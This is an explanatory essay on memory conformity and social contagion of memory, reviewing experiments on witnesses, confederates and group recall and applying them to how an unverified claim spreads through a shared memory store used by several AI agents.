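# Social contagion of memory and shared memory stores in multi-agent systems

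## How a claim passes from one memory to another

People who witness something together usually talk about it afterwards. A detail that only one of them mentioned then turns up in the others' accounts, and some of them come to remember seeing it themselves. Psychologists call this memory conformity or social contagion of memory. A similar problem has emerged with the spread of AI agents, programs in which a language model works through a task by reading, writing and calling tools. Agents working on the same job often keep their notes in a shared memory, so a mistaken note can reach every agent that looks up the subject.

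Suppose that three agents, A, B and C, look after a company's customer records. A tries to change a row in the database and gets an error. It guesses that the database is read-only and writes this to the team's shared store as a fact. The error actually occurred because A's login lacked permission to make changes. The next day, B has to add phone numbers to the records. It looks up what the team knows about the database, retrieves A's entry and decides to put the phone numbers in a separate file. B then stores its own note that new customer data belongs in a separate file because the database does not accept changes. When C faces the same question, it finds two entries that agree and treats the matter as settled.

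Nobody in this case lied, and the only evidence for the claim is one failed attempt to change a row. Yet C sees two notes by different agents, in different words and about different tasks, which is almost what two separate checks would have produced. At some point between A's guess and C's plan, the team began to treat the claim as known. The experiments on people and on agents help to find the step at which that happens.

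### Conformity, contagion and the reasons for them

*When Eyewitnesses Talk*, a review by Wright, Memon and colleagues of research on witnesses who confer, describes a famous case of a claim passing from one person to another. Three employees were present when Timothy McVeigh rented the truck he used in the Oklahoma City bombing. Two at first thought he had come alone, but the third, who was more confident, remembered an accomplice. After the three had talked, the other two also came to believe there had been an accomplice. The FBI now thinks this man was an innocent customer who rented a different truck the next day.

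It helps to distinguish memory conformity from social contagion of memory, although Wright and colleagues treat them as two names for one phenomenon. In memory conformity, a person's report of an event moves towards what someone else has said about it, whether or not the person's memory has changed. *Magic and memory*, an experiment that used conjuring to test eyewitnesses, defines the term in much the same way, by the similarity of two people's reports after a discussion. Social contagion of memory is narrower because it requires a detail supplied by another person to enter someone's own memory, so that they later recall it as part of the event. A witness who agrees with another only to avoid an argument therefore shows conformity but not contagion.

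Both terms apply whether the detail is true or false. *Does collaborative remembering serve a directive function?* describes contagion neutrally, as the spread of information that only one member of a group had at first, and notes that it is usually framed negatively. If the third employee had been right about the accomplice, the same conversation would have made two testimonies more accurate. Experimenters plant errors because errors are easy to trace. In *Explorations in the social contagion of memory* (2002), the errors Meade and Roediger planted were objects missing from the scenes their participants had viewed.

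One reason people repeat another person's mistake is that disagreeing is unpleasant. Psychologists call this normative influence. In a 1996 experiment by Baron, Vandello and Brunsman, participants had to pick a culprit out of a line-up in the company of a confederate, an assistant of the experimenters who posed as another participant and gave wrong answers. In the easy version of the task, most participants would have known the right answer, but some went along with the confederate anyway. *Online misinformation can distort witnesses' memories* reports that twice as many did so when they believed they were only supplying pilot data as when they were told that police and courts would use the results.

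In the hard version of the same task, by contrast, participants who believed that police and courts would use their answers went along with the wrong confederate more often. They wanted to be right, did not trust their own memory, and thought the other person knew the answer. This is informational influence, and it depends on how knowledgeable the other person seems. Gabbert, Memon and Wright told members of a pair that they had seen a picture for half as long, or twice as long, as their partner. Those who thought they had seen it for less time were more likely to believe their partner. Skagerberg and Wright told students how many other people had made the same choice as they had from a line-up. The students' confidence in their own memory rose and fell with the level of agreement when the others were police officers, but not when they were schoolchildren. Informational influence also affects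 answers given in secret, where people have no need to appear agreeable, and Wright and colleagues report large conformity effects in both secret and public answers.

The remaining reason is a mistake about the source of the detail, where the person heard it but now remembers seeing it. Only this is contagion in the strict sense, and it accounts for less of the measured conformity than one might expect. Gabbert, Memon and Wright asked participants to circle whatever they had written down but remembered only from their co-witness. Participants circled about half of the wrongly recalled items, which means they knew where those had come from and had reported them anyway. In *Reevaluating the potency of the memory conformity effect* (2009), the effect shrank substantially when the experimenters discouraged participants from reporting details they remembered only from the second source. So a fair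 part of the effect comes from trusting the other source, or from taking the instructions to allow such details. The other half of the items in the Gabbert experiment is harder to explain this way, because participants said they remembered those details from the original event.

### Source monitoring

Source monitoring is judging where a remembered item came from, for example whether one saw it, heard it from someone or inferred it. The standard account, which Marcia Johnson and her colleagues set out in 1993 and Johnson and Mitchell summarise in *Source Monitoring*, holds that people work out a memory's source from the features of what comes to mind, because memories normally have no label naming their source. Memories of real events tend to include more colour, place and time, while memories of imagined events include more traces of the effort of imagining. *Monitoring what is real* gives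 the example of someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures, and so probably heard it on the radio. Most of these judgements are quick and unreflective. People can also check more slowly, as when someone vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party but rejects the memory after recalling that Frank was out of town that week. They mostly make this effort when a mistake would have serious consequences.

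The features overlap (some dreams are more vivid than some waking events), so a method that usually works will sometimes fail. Johnson and Mitchell stress that the same mechanism produces right and wrong attributions. Errors become more common when something distracts a person during the event, when two sources resemble each other, or when the person judges in a hurry or by a lax standard. Conversation between witnesses creates this resemblance, since both accounts concern the same event and a listener may well picture the scene while hearing about it. People can also mistake an inference for something they saw or heard. In a 1973 experiment, people who had heard that a man dropped a delicate glass pitcher on the floor often remembered hearing that he broke it. Agent A made this kind of mistake when it observed an error message, inferred that the database was read-only, and recorded the inference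 as an observation.

### What a shared memory store is

A language model works only with what it learned in training and its context, which is the text it is currently given. For an agent, this text includes the instructions, the conversation so far, the files it has opened and the results of its tool calls. A's context held the command that failed, the error message, and A's own reasoning with whatever "probably" it contained. When a task ends, or the text outgrows the context's length limit, the software that runs the agent clears or shortens the context. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, describes the usual design as episodic, meaning that an agent takes a task, calls its tools, returns a result and resets, losing what it observed and which tool outputs it had trusted. This is wasteful, but it also means that a mistake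 normally disappears when the episode ends.

A memory store keeps selected text outside the context, where it survives the reset. A shared memory store is a persistent record that several agents can write to and retrieve from. Designs vary, but a common one works like this. An agent, or a separate program that goes through its transcript, composes an entry of a sentence or two. The store saves the text together with an embedding, a long list of numbers that a second model computes from the text in such a way that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. Later another agent sends a query, say "can we change the customer database?" The store computes the embedding of the query, q, and compares it with the embedding e of every entry, often by the cosine of the angle between them:

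sim(q, e) = (q · e) / (‖q‖ ‖e‖)

The value is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. The software then copies the highest-scoring entries, perhaps five, into the agent's context, where the agent reads them along with its instructions and tool results.

This kind of similarity depends on an entry's subject matter, not on whether the entry is true or how its writer arrived at it. A restatement tends to score well on the same queries as the original, so a search is likely to return both A's entry and B's, which is how C gets its two agreeing notes. C receives only the sentences, without the failed command or the error message. Once A's context is gone, A has only the sentences too, so if it queries the store next week, it gets back its own guess stated as a fact.

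A store could do better than human memory here, because its designers can attach the tag that people's memories lack. They can record who wrote an entry, when, on what evidence and from which earlier entries. The record of which source or earlier entry a claim was derived from is called its lineage. In practice, the tag is easily lost. According to Ding and colleagues, flat-text memory loses source attribution, and summarising makes this worse by merging many episodes with known sources into one statement with none. An agent that reads such a statement has to guess its source from the wording, but "The customer database is read-only" reads the same whether or not somebody tested the database.

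Agents can also pass claims to one another without a store. If A had sent B a direct message, B would have known the sender and could have asked what the claim rested on, but the message would have been lost with the two agents' contexts unless one of them saved it. An entry in a store stays available to readers A never had in mind, including agents that start work months later. A shared document, such as a project plan that everyone edits, lasts just as long, but a reader normally gets all of it, including the text around the sentence about the database and any objection written underneath. An editor who knows better can also delete the sentence in the one place it appears. A store returns fragments and may hold the same claim in five wordings, so correcting one can leave the other four unchanged. The boundaries between these channels are not sharp. In MetaGPT, a system from 2023, agents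 publish messages to a common pool and subscribe to the ones they need. Ding and colleagues count that pool as effectively shared state, with no provision for deleting or revoking anything.

### From admission to an established memory

We need names for the steps by which a claim spreads to say when the team's error took hold. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, built a test system in which each step can be observed separately. Six agents share one memory store for six rounds, and the system logs every write and retrieval.

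Admission is the decision to let a candidate claim into the shared store, where other agents can retrieve it. In the system of Li and colleagues, an agent proposes a claim with its evidence, and an admission policy then picks one of four actions: promote the claim, request more evidence, keep the claim private, or abstain. Only promotion changes the store, and every agent can retrieve the promoted claim from the next round. The policy is not given the claim's truth value or told who will read it. Many problematic claims reach this stage without anyone intending harm. The test set in *When Not to Write Memory* (2026) includes claims that agents copied from one another, claims that are out of date, and claims that do not apply in the setting at hand. The database example had no admission policy, so A's claim entered the store as soon as A wrote it.

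Exposure is an agent's retrieval of an entry, whether or not the agent believes it. The log gives it directly. If F is the set of false entries in the store and R(b) the set of agents that retrieved entry b, the reach of the error is the number of different agents that retrieved at least one false entry:

reach = | ⋃ R(b) | for all b in F

B and C retrieved A's entry, and C also retrieved B's. The reach is two, because C counts once however many versions it reads.

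An agent adopts a claim when it asserts the claim as true after reading it in the store or hearing it from a peer. Exposure does not guarantee adoption. B might have ignored the entry, or written that an earlier note calls the database read-only but that nobody has confirmed this. To measure adoption, Li and colleagues ask a targeted question of a separate agent, the consumer, which can consult only the store, and grade whether its answer asserts the false value. With no competing entry in view, it nearly always does. The consumer has no other way to check the claim, whereas B could have tried the database. Of the three human reasons for repeating an error, informational influence looks closest to what B did, because B had no observation of its own, a colleague's note offered one, and no colleague was present to offend.

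Adoption alone leaves nothing behind once the software clears B's context. In write-back, an agent restates a retrieved entry and stores the restatement as a new entry, which remains after the context is cleared. Write-back is the hardest step to observe. The log in Li and colleagues' system records what an agent had retrieved before it wrote, but not which of those entries the new sentence restates. The experimenters depend on the agents' own declarations for that, and agents built on Qwen3.5-9B, one of the four models, never made any. Write-back increases the number of entries that agree without adding independent support, which is evidence from sources that did not copy one another or share an origin. After B's note, the store holds two entries against the database, but both are still based on one error message.

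An established memory is a claim that agents who never saw its origin assert without qualification and use as a basis for later work. Admission is not enough, since agents may never retrieve the entry, and exposure is not enough either. Adoption comes close, but a single unqualified answer is still easy to take back if no work rests on it. Write-back is not necessary, since a hundred agents could all adopt A's original sentence and build on it, but it adds apparent confirmation and lengthens the path back to the guess. In the example, B already treats the claim as established, because it never saw the error message, stated the claim without qualification and designed a file around it. Once C does the same, the claim is established for the team. A single attempt to change a row, with the right login, would still refute it, but by then B's file of phone numbers exists and C's plan assumes it.

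## One partner's error in another person's recall

An experimenter can study how an error spreads between two people by employing one of them and deciding which errors that person makes. Roediger, Meade and Bergman did this in a 2001 experiment whose procedure many researchers have since copied. A participant and a confederate look at photographs of six household scenes: a toolbox, a bathroom, a kitchen, a bedroom, a closet and a desk. Each photograph shows about 24 objects but lacks a few that people would expect to find there. Some participants see each scene for 15 seconds and others for 60. The participant and confederate then take turns recalling objects aloud until each has named six per scene.

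Numbers (2011), in *The Social Contagion of Memory*, reports that for three of the six scenes, the confederate at this stage named two objects that had not been there, one typical of such a room and one less typical. In the bedroom, these were an alarm clock and a bottle of cologne. The confederate made no mistakes about the other three scenes, which served as the control, so six of the 36 objects were false. Finally, the participant sat alone and wrote down as many objects as possible from each scene, but was told to include only those that had certainly been in the picture.

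Participants wrote down the absent objects more often when the confederate had named them than when nobody had. The effect was larger for those who had seen the scenes for only 15 seconds, and larger for expected objects, such as a toaster in the kitchen, than for less expected ones, such as oven mitts.

Earlier experiments on false memory had usually put the error in a text. In a well-known one from 1978, participants saw slides of a traffic accident that included a stop sign, then read an account that mentioned a yield sign. Huff, Davis and Meade (2013), in *The effects of initial testing on false recall and false recognition*, point out two ways social contagion experiments differ. Someone who reads such an account may assume that the experimenter wrote it and knows the answer, whereas the confederate seems to be another student with an equally fallible memory. The yield sign also contradicts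 the stop sign, while a toaster in a kitchen scene contradicts nothing the participant remembers. Participants in social contagion experiments typically recall about a third of the objects in a scene, so they can infer little from not remembering a toaster.

*The influences of partner accuracy and partner memory ability* (Numbers, Meade and Perga, 2014) measured how often people recall absent objects without a partner's suggestion. When the confederate made no mistakes, participants recalled 23% of the expected absent objects and 6% of the unexpected ones. When a third of the confederate's objects were false, the figures rose to 51% and 25%. The suggestion therefore added 28 percentage points for expected objects and 19 for unexpected ones. Participants made more errors with expected objects, but they would have made almost half of those without the suggestion. Two people can therefore both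 recall a toaster that was never in the kitchen, even if neither mentioned it to the other, because both know what kitchens usually contain.

### Warnings, repetition and an absent partner

A participant who trusts the confederate might write down the toaster without remembering it. Meade and Roediger tried to prevent this in the first two of their four experiments in 2002. They warned participants that the other person's answers might give them false memories. They also gave them a source-monitoring test, which listed 36 objects, half of them from the scenes. For each object, participants could answer that it had been in the scene, that the other person had mentioned it, both, or neither. This let them attribute the toaster to the confederate without denying that they had heard of it. The effect persisted both after the warning and on the source test. Numbers and colleagues list this work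 among the studies in which warnings reduced false memories, so the warning seems to have helped some participants but not all.

In the third experiment, Meade and Roediger varied how often participants encountered the false suggestion, and false recall and false recognition rose with the number of repetitions. Huff and colleagues later used a similar design. Their participants read five sheets, believing that a different earlier participant had written each one, and circled the objects they found pleasant, which made them attend to every item. Each absent object appeared on zero, one or four sheets. In the first of three experiments, participants later recalled 6% of the absent objects that appeared on no sheet, 15% of those on one and 40% of those on four. In the second, the figures were 3%, 12% and 27%.

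This rise has two possible causes, because the repeated object appeared on sheets supposedly written by four different people. Reading a word four times makes it more familiar, and people can mistake familiarity for memory. Four witnesses who mention a toaster are also better evidence than one if they did not copy from each other, and participants had no reason to suspect that the experimenters had arranged all four. Repetition may also matter more than plausibility, but the two experiments gave different results. In the first, participants recalled 22% of the expected objects and 7% of the unexpected ones after a single suggestion, but about 40% of each after four. In the second, they still recalled more of the expected objects even after four suggestions.

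Meade and Roediger's fourth experiment compared a real confederate with a simulated one, whose answers participants received in writing. On the recognition and source test, participants accepted more errors from the real person, but the difference is smaller than one might expect if contagion depended on seeing and hearing the partner. Carnero-Sierra and Menor (2021), in *Aging Does Not Enhance Social Contagion Effect*, describe the written version as equally strong and used it in their own experiment. Twenty adults aged 60 to 88 and 20 younger adults recalled scenes by taking turns with a stack of cards, which the experimenter presented as an earlier participant's answers. Both groups later falsely recalled more objects from the scenes for which the cards contained errors.

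The older participants recalled fewer of the real objects than the younger ones, 31% against 45%, but they did not adopt significantly more of the false ones. Carnero-Sierra and Menor acknowledge that with 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. Their more telling observation is that when the cards with the absent objects came up, participants often said spontaneously that they remembered those objects.

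Viewing time had no clear effect in this experiment, although 15 seconds had produced more contagion than 60 in the original one. Carnero-Sierra and Menor mention earlier work with the same photographs in which the shorter time mattered when a person was present but not when participants read the answers. Meade and Roediger also found no difference between 5 and 15 seconds with a live confederate. A weaker memory of the scene probably makes people rely more on their partner, but these results do not show a simple relationship.

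The written versions of the experiment are the closer comparison for a team of agents with a shared store. Carnero-Sierra and Menor's participants had only a few words on a card, and a partner's errors still entered their recall.

### A partner who is always wrong

The original confederate was right about five objects in six. People might accept occasional errors from such a partner but become suspicious of one who makes many. Numbers and colleagues tested this with 72 students, 18 in each of four conditions, in which 0, 33, 66 or 100% of the objects the confederate named were false. In the 100% condition, the confederate named no object that had been in the picture over 36 turns.

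The researchers expected contagion to fall as the errors mounted. Participants who heard one false object after another should have noticed conflicts with their own memory, and then applied a stricter standard to anything they might have got from the partner. The researchers tracked the same two absent objects per scene in every condition, so that the figures would be comparable:

| False objects among the partner's | Expected objects recalled | Unexpected objects recalled | Average |
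|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23% | 6% | 15% |
| 33% | 51% | 25% | 38% |
| 66% | 49% | 29% | 39% |
| 100% | 45% | 19% | 32% |

The average is slightly lower for the partner who was always wrong, but the three conditions with errors did not differ significantly. In a Bayesian comparison, the probability that the partner's accuracy made no difference was 0.86. With only 18 people per condition, a small reduction is still possible, but the results rule out the large drop one would expect if participants had been tracking the partner's accuracy. The table counts only two absent objects per scene. The partner who was always wrong also named four others for every scene, and if participants adopted those at a similar rate, they ended up with about three times as many false memories as the table counts.

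It is not foolish to trust the usual confederate, as a rough calculation shows. In the first experiment by Huff and colleagues, participants correctly placed 58% of the real objects in the scenes, and wrongly placed 28% of the absent objects that nobody had suggested there. Suppose these rates also hold for a participant who hears the partner say "toaster". The participant will fail to recognise a real toaster 42% of the time and an absent one 72% of the time. Not recognising it therefore multiplies the odds that it was there by 0.42/0.72, or about 0.58. For a partner who is right about 30 objects in 36, the odds before this adjustment are 5 to 1, so the participant should arrive at

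5 × 0.58 ≈ 2.9

or a probability of about 74% that there was a toaster. For a partner who is wrong about two objects in three, the odds start at 1 to 2, and the probability comes down to about 23%.

A participant who weighed the evidence this way would believe the first partner and doubt the second. Participants also had enough information to tell the two extremes apart, since on the same assumptions they would recognise about 21 of the 36 objects from a partner who was always right, but about 10 from one who was always wrong. They do not seem to have used this information. In a final questionnaire, they rated their partner's credibility and memory, and said whether they would work with the same person again if $50 depended on the partner's accuracy. Their answers did not differ significantly between the conditions.

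Two further experiments gave participants more obvious reasons to doubt their partner. In one, participants first watched their partner do very badly on a related memory task, but they adopted the partner's false objects as readily as before. In the other, they saw the partner fail on a practice round of the household-scene task. This reduced their false memories on a recognition test, where they judged one object at a time, but not in free recall. Numbers and colleagues cite similar 2012 work by Jaeger and colleagues, in which participants saw the answers of a fictitious earlier participant who was right 75, 50 or 25% of the time. Participants treated even unreliable sources as generally informative, especially when they were unsure themselves.

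An experimenter's warnings reduce contagion even when they contain no true information about the partner. A partner's record of mistakes has little effect unless it comes from the same task, which limits how much accuracy can protect a group. People seem to start by assuming that others remember things roughly as they happened, and to check this assumption much less often than they could.

### Recalling alone first

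Earlier evidence conflicts on whether recalling an event alone first protects people's memory from someone else's version. In a 1977 experiment by Loftus, participants who had first answered a question about the colour of a green car were less likely to call it blue after reading that it was. Chan and colleagues, however, repeatedly found that an early test made people more receptive to misleading details in a later narrative. They suggested that the test draws attention to particular details, so people take more notice when those details come up again in the narrative.

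Huff and colleagues used the household scenes to try an early test, in which half of the 72 participants in each experiment spent 12 minutes writing down what they could remember. The others did arithmetic. Everyone then read the five sheets. The early test improved later recall of the real objects, from 29 to 34% in the first experiment, but did not significantly change how many absent objects participants recalled, possibly because it had given them errors of their own. Participants listed 9% of the absent objects before anyone had suggested them, and mostly listed the same ones again at the end. In the second experiment, the researchers therefore marked every answer on the early test as right or wrong. Participants dropped many of their own mistakes, but as a group they still adopted about as many of the suggested ones.

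The early test did reduce errors when participants were asked where an object had come from. In the first experiment, participants who had taken it placed 37% of the absent objects in the scenes, compared with 48% for those who had not. The gap was almost the same in the second experiment. In the third, participants took the source test without a final recall test before it, and after four suggestions the figures were 42% with the early test and 67% without.

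Part of this protection was against errors in general, not only suggested ones. Across the three experiments, participants who had taken the early test were also 7 to 9 percentage points less likely to wrongly recall objects that were not mentioned on any sheet. Recalling the scenes early may have given them a better idea of what was in the photographs. Still, the same people who wrote down a false object when asked what had been in the kitchen were better at rejecting it when asked where they had come across it. They had some information about its source but did not use it until the question required them to.

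### Witnesses who talk

Two real witnesses can hesitate, argue or ask each other whether they are sure, whereas a confederate follows a script and participants cannot question a written account. To study such conversations, researchers usually show the two members of a pair slightly different versions of an event while letting them believe that they saw the same thing. Each can then sincerely report details that the other cannot have seen.

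In 2000, Wright, Self and Justice showed pairs of participants 21 pictures of a wallet theft. Twenty were identical for both partners, but the other showed an accomplice to only one of them. The participants' first memories were quite accurate, yet in three-quarters of the pairs at least one answer moved towards the partner's after they had talked, according to Numbers. The person who gives way has not necessarily been careless, because both partners believe they are discussing the same pictures and naturally conclude that one of them is mistaken when they disagree about the accomplice. Gabbert, Memon and Wright later found that the person who speaks first in such a conversation is less likely to conform.

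Gabbert, Memon and Allan used film instead in 2003. Each member of a pair watched a video of a young woman entering an empty office to return a book. The researchers had filmed the scene from two angles, so each version contained details that the other lacked, and only one version showed her taking money from a wallet. Some pairs then discussed the film before everyone recalled it alone. Of those who had talked, 71% reported at least one detail that they could only have got from their partner. Older and younger adults were equally susceptible. The 71% is a share of people, whereas the percentages from the household scenes are shares of objects, so comparing them does not show that conversation is twice as contagious as a confederate.

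Here the partner was right that the woman took the money, so a witness who adds the theft to an account of the film makes that account more complete. But the witness also falsely implies having seen the theft, which could lead an investigator to count one observation twice.

The murder of Anna Lindh, the Swedish foreign minister, shows how this can affect an investigation. A man stabbed her in a Stockholm department store in September 2003, and she died the next day. Before interviewing the witnesses, the police kept several of them together in a room, where they talked. One said the attacker had worn a camouflage jacket, and others then gave the same description to the police, who used it in their search. Security camera pictures from the store showed that the killer had worn something else. If the witnesses hadn't talked, probably only one of them would have mentioned the jacket, and the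 police would have had reason to treat the detail with care.

We cannot tell from the Lindh case how many of these witnesses came to picture the jacket and how many merely repeated what they had heard. The case also lacks a control, since nobody knows what the witnesses would have said if the police had separated them. The experiments provide one by comparing people who talked with people who did not. But the case does show that the effect is not limited to students with nothing at stake.

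### Changed memory or changed report

Agreement out of politeness, which psychologists call public compliance, is unlikely to explain most of the errors in the household-scene experiments. Participants wrote their final answers alone, some minutes after the conversation, and the partner never saw them. In the versions with cards and sheets, participants had no partner to please.

Informational influence, or trust in the partner's memory, is harder to exclude. Researchers can look for it by asking participants to mark each object they recall as "remember" if they can recollect something specific about seeing it, or "know" if they lack such details but are sure it was there. In the original 2001 experiment, participants marked most of the confederate's false objects as "know". Numbers and colleagues found the same. When a third of the partner's objects were false, participants recalled 38%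 of the critical absent objects, 11% with a "remember" and 28% with a "know" (the figures are rounded). With an accurate partner, these were 4% and 11%. So the partner's errors did produce more reports of specific recollection, but more than two-thirds of the increase came from "know" responses. A person who believes the toaster was there because somebody else mentioned it could well mark it "know".

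Source tests were meant to settle the matter, and Numbers considers that they did, because participants placed the confederate's objects in the scene although they could have attributed them to the confederate alone. The detailed answers suggest more caution. This is how the participants in the first experiment by Huff and colleagues who had not taken an early test accounted for the absent objects:

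| Where participants placed an absent object | On no sheet | On one sheet | On four sheets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the scene | 26% | 29% | 21% |
| In the scene and on the sheets | 6% | 19% | 43% |
| Only on the sheets | 14% | 34% | 26% |
| In neither | 54% | 17% | 9% |

The whole increase from suggesting an object four times is in the second row. Participants did not become more likely to say that they had come across the object only in the scene, and the other two experiments show the same pattern. Most participants who accepted a repeated object therefore knew that others had mentioned it, and claimed to have seen it as well. They may have had a false memory, in which an imagined toaster became part of the photograph. Or they may have concluded that they must have seen the toaster because four people were unlikely to be wrong about it. The source test cannot separate these two explanations,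 although it does identify people who know that they are only repeating someone else's detail.

The difficulty is partly one of definition. *On the persuadability of memory* asks whether changing people's memories is more than changing their minds, and notes that psychologists have long written of "persuading" people to remember things. A person can firmly believe that an event happened without recollecting it, and can answer most memory tests from that belief alone.

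Edelson, Sharot and colleagues (2011), in *Following the crowd*, separated trust from lasting change in memory more directly, by removing the reason for trust. Their participants watched a documentary-style film in small groups and took a memory test individually a few days later. Some days after that, they answered the questions again in a brain scanner, this time after seeing what they believed were their group members' answers. For some questions that a participant had earlier answered correctly and confidently, the experimenters showed only wrong answers. Participants then gave the wrong answer nearly 70% of the time. Finally, the experimenters told them that the answers they had seen were random and asked them the questions again.

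Participants now had no group to agree with and no reason to think the answers were informative. They returned to their original, correct answer in about 60% of the cases where they had conformed, and kept the wrong answer in the rest. The false answers therefore caused a lasting error in a little more than a quarter of the memories the experimenters had targeted, all of which participants had at first recalled confidently and correctly.

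The group did not necessarily rewrite all of these memories. People forget parts of a film in the days between tests, and they change some answers without anyone's influence. Participants had also given the wrong answer themselves in the scanner, and may later have remembered that answer rather than the film. An agent that writes its own answers back to memory can be misled in a similar way. Whichever mechanism was at work, the errors persisted after participants had lost their reason for believing them, which neither politeness nor trust in the group can explain.

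The scans help to show that temporary and lasting errors differ from the start. Participants gave wrong answers in the scanner whenever they conformed, so those answers did not reveal which errors would last. Edelson and colleagues found that lasting errors, unlike temporary ones, went with more activity in the amygdala, a region with a role in emotion and social signals, and with stronger coupling between the amygdala and the hippocampus, which is central to forming memories. This difference would be expected if some false answers affected the stored memory as participants read them, while others changed only what participants said.

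This remains a correlation, because the experimenters could choose which questions received false answers but not which errors would last. The memories behind the lasting errors may have been weaker to begin with, in some way that confidence ratings do not capture. The scans also do not show whether the original memory had gone or had survived alongside a newer, more accessible one. Stronger coupling does not show what a participant experienced either, since it might occur both in someone who had come to picture the false detail and in someone who had only become convinced of it.

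Edelson, Dudai and colleagues later proposed a model of why some errors resist correction, in *Brain Substrates of Recovery from Misleading Influence* (2014). They linked the amygdala's influence on the hippocampus during the misleading episode to weaker activity afterwards in a part of the prefrontal cortex that they associate with correcting the error. On this account, what happens when a person first takes in the false answer affects how well a later correction will work. Like the earlier scans, the model describes only which patterns of activity occur together and in what order.

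Participants who recovered had watched the film themselves and had once known the right answer, so they could return to it. A participant who never noticed whether there was a toaster has no right answer to return to, and neither does agent B in the database example. If B learned that A's entry was a guess, it could stop relying on the entry but would have nothing to replace it with.

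## Recall in groups and along chains of people

People who remember things together fill one another's gaps and catch one another's mistakes, which is the usual argument for doing so. If one witness never noticed whether there was a toaster in the kitchen, another may have. But groups recall less than one would expect from what their members know, and members can adopt one another's mistakes along with correct details.

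### Scoring a group's memory

In collaborative recall, two or more people recall the same material together. Three people together nearly always remember more than one person, so comparing a group with an individual is a poor test of whether talking helped. Researchers compare the group with a nominal group, the same number of people who studied the same material but recalled it alone. The experimenter combines their answers and counts each item once.

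Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cara look at a picture of ten kitchen objects and separately write down what they remember. Ann lists the kettle, the sink, the bread and the clock. Ben lists the sink, the bread and the chair, and Cara lists the bread and the broom. They have given nine answers but named only six different objects, so as a nominal group they score 6 out of 10. If three other people recall the picture together and name five objects, they have done better than Ann but named one fewer than the nominal group. A nominal group's errors are also pooled. If Ben adds a toaster and Cara a radio, neither of which was in the picture, both count against the group, because nobody had a chance to object.

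Weldon and Bellinger (1997), in *Collective Memory*, compared students in groups of three in this way. In their first experiment, 192 students rated 40 pictures and words without knowing that a memory test would follow, and later had seven minutes to recall them. In the second, 120 students listened twice to "War of the Ghosts", a Native American folk tale, and the researchers counted how many of its 42 statements they could reproduce. These are the average scores over two attempts:

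| | One person | Best of three people | Three people together | Nominal group of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures and words | 28% | 36% | 48% | 57% |
| Story | 47% | 56% | 60% | 73% |

In both experiments, groups recalled about a sixth less than three people did separately, a loss psychologists call collaborative inhibition. The loss was at least as large for a story as for a list, even though a plot might be expected to help group members recall what comes next. The groups seem to have left much of the telling to one person. Weldon and Bellinger watched videotapes of eight groups whose members had first recalled the story alone, and in six of them the person who had remembered most also dominated the joint version.

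People may make less effort in a group, or forget what they wanted to say while someone else is talking. The most common explanation, however, is that everyone organises the material in their own way while learning it and recalls it best in that order, so someone working through the animals on a list loses their place when a partner says "hammer". In *A Comparison of Group and Individual Remembering*, Basden and colleagues (1997) tested this explanation in four experiments. In line with it, groups kept items of the same category together less than individuals did.

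Experimenters can produce a similar loss in people tested alone. A person who is given some of the studied words as hints recalls fewer of the remaining words than someone who gets no hints. Laziness cannot explain this effect, since the person has nobody to leave the work to. *The Many Faces of Part-List Cuing* describes how researchers came to link the effect to the loss in groups. Guynn (2024), in *Empirical factors affecting memory in collaborative versus nominal groups*, reports a consensus that cognitive causes matter more than social ones.

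*A context-based model of collaborative inhibition during memory search* offers a related account, based on simulated groups of 3 and 16. When people listen to one another, their states of mind become more alike, so they search their memories from similar starting points. People who search alone are more likely to search different parts of their memories. In the simulations, the groups whose members became most alike also recalled the least.

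Although people recall less as a group, working together helps them when they later recall alone. In Weldon and Bellinger's first experiment, people who had recalled the list with others then recalled 40% of it alone, compared with 30% for those who had worked alone both times. With the story, the figures were 57% and 48%. This is most likely because they had heard their partners mention things they would otherwise have missed. They could not confirm most of these details, so their willingness to accept what a partner says also leaves them open to contagion. Some of what the group fails to mention stays harder to remember, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Outer Workings of Interacting Minds*.

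### Errors that groups correct and errors they spread

Whether groups make more or fewer errors depends partly on what they are compared with. On the first attempt at the list, Weldon and Bellinger's groups named an average of 1.63 items that had not been on it, and individuals named 1.27, but the difference was not significant. Three individuals would make about 3.8 such errors between them, few of which are likely to coincide, so the groups probably made fewer errors than a nominal group. The groups also gave more correct answers than individuals did, so a smaller share of their answers was wrong, about one in 12 compared with one in ten.

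The clearest evidence that people correct each other's errors comes from *Examining the time course of post collaborative benefits across word lists*. In this study, 252 people studied lists of words from familiar categories, with the five most typical members of each category left out. Pairs who recalled the lists together wrongly recalled 15% of the missing words, while nominal pairs, made by combining the answers of two people who worked alone, recalled 35%. The average person working alone must therefore have recalled at least 17.5% of the missing words, slightly more than a pair working together.

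Partners may have talked each other out of mistakes, but errors could also have fallen because conversation disrupted recall, keeping false items from coming to mind as well as real ones. To explain the result, disruption would have to affect errors far more than correct answers, because errors fell by more than half, whereas Weldon and Bellinger's groups lost only a sixth of the correct items. The two experiments used different materials, so this comparison is only suggestive.

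Groups correct errors better when their members have to agree. Weldon and Bellinger note that groups made slightly fewer errors than individuals in a 1989 study by Vollrath and colleagues, which required unanimous decisions, but more errors in experiments by Basden and colleagues, which did not. A member who doubts an item has to speak up if everyone must approve the list, but can otherwise let it pass.

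Valle, Krizovenska and colleagues (2025), in *Social Network Structure Shapes the Formation of True and False Memories*, cite several studies in which groups that took turns recalled more false items than either nominal groups or groups that talked freely. They therefore used turn-taking in their own experiment. Their 170 participants studied ten lists of ten related words, recalled them alone, and then discussed them in three online chats with different partners. In the chats, each person had to name one word at a time or type "pass". The rate of words unrelated to any list was 7 to 8% when participants first recalled alone, 25 to 28% in the chats, and 8 to 9% when they recalled alone again.

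These figures are a rough guide, because a chat differs from a solitary test in more than turn-taking. People may have guessed when it was their turn and they had nothing to say, which would explain the figures. Most of these guesses did not last, since the rate fell almost to its earlier level after the chats. The confederate experiments with household scenes also used turn-taking, which may have made partners' errors harder to challenge than in an ordinary conversation.

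Errors that fit the material are more persistent. Valle and colleagues used lists of words that were all related to a word not on the list, called a lure. For example, "sleep" is the lure for a list with "bed", "tired" and "dream". After the chats, participants recalled more lures than before, and also more listed words. The study had no comparison group that recalled twice without talking, so some of this increase may come from the second attempt alone. Basden, Reysen and Basden reported in 2002 that people can pass lures to one another in group recall.

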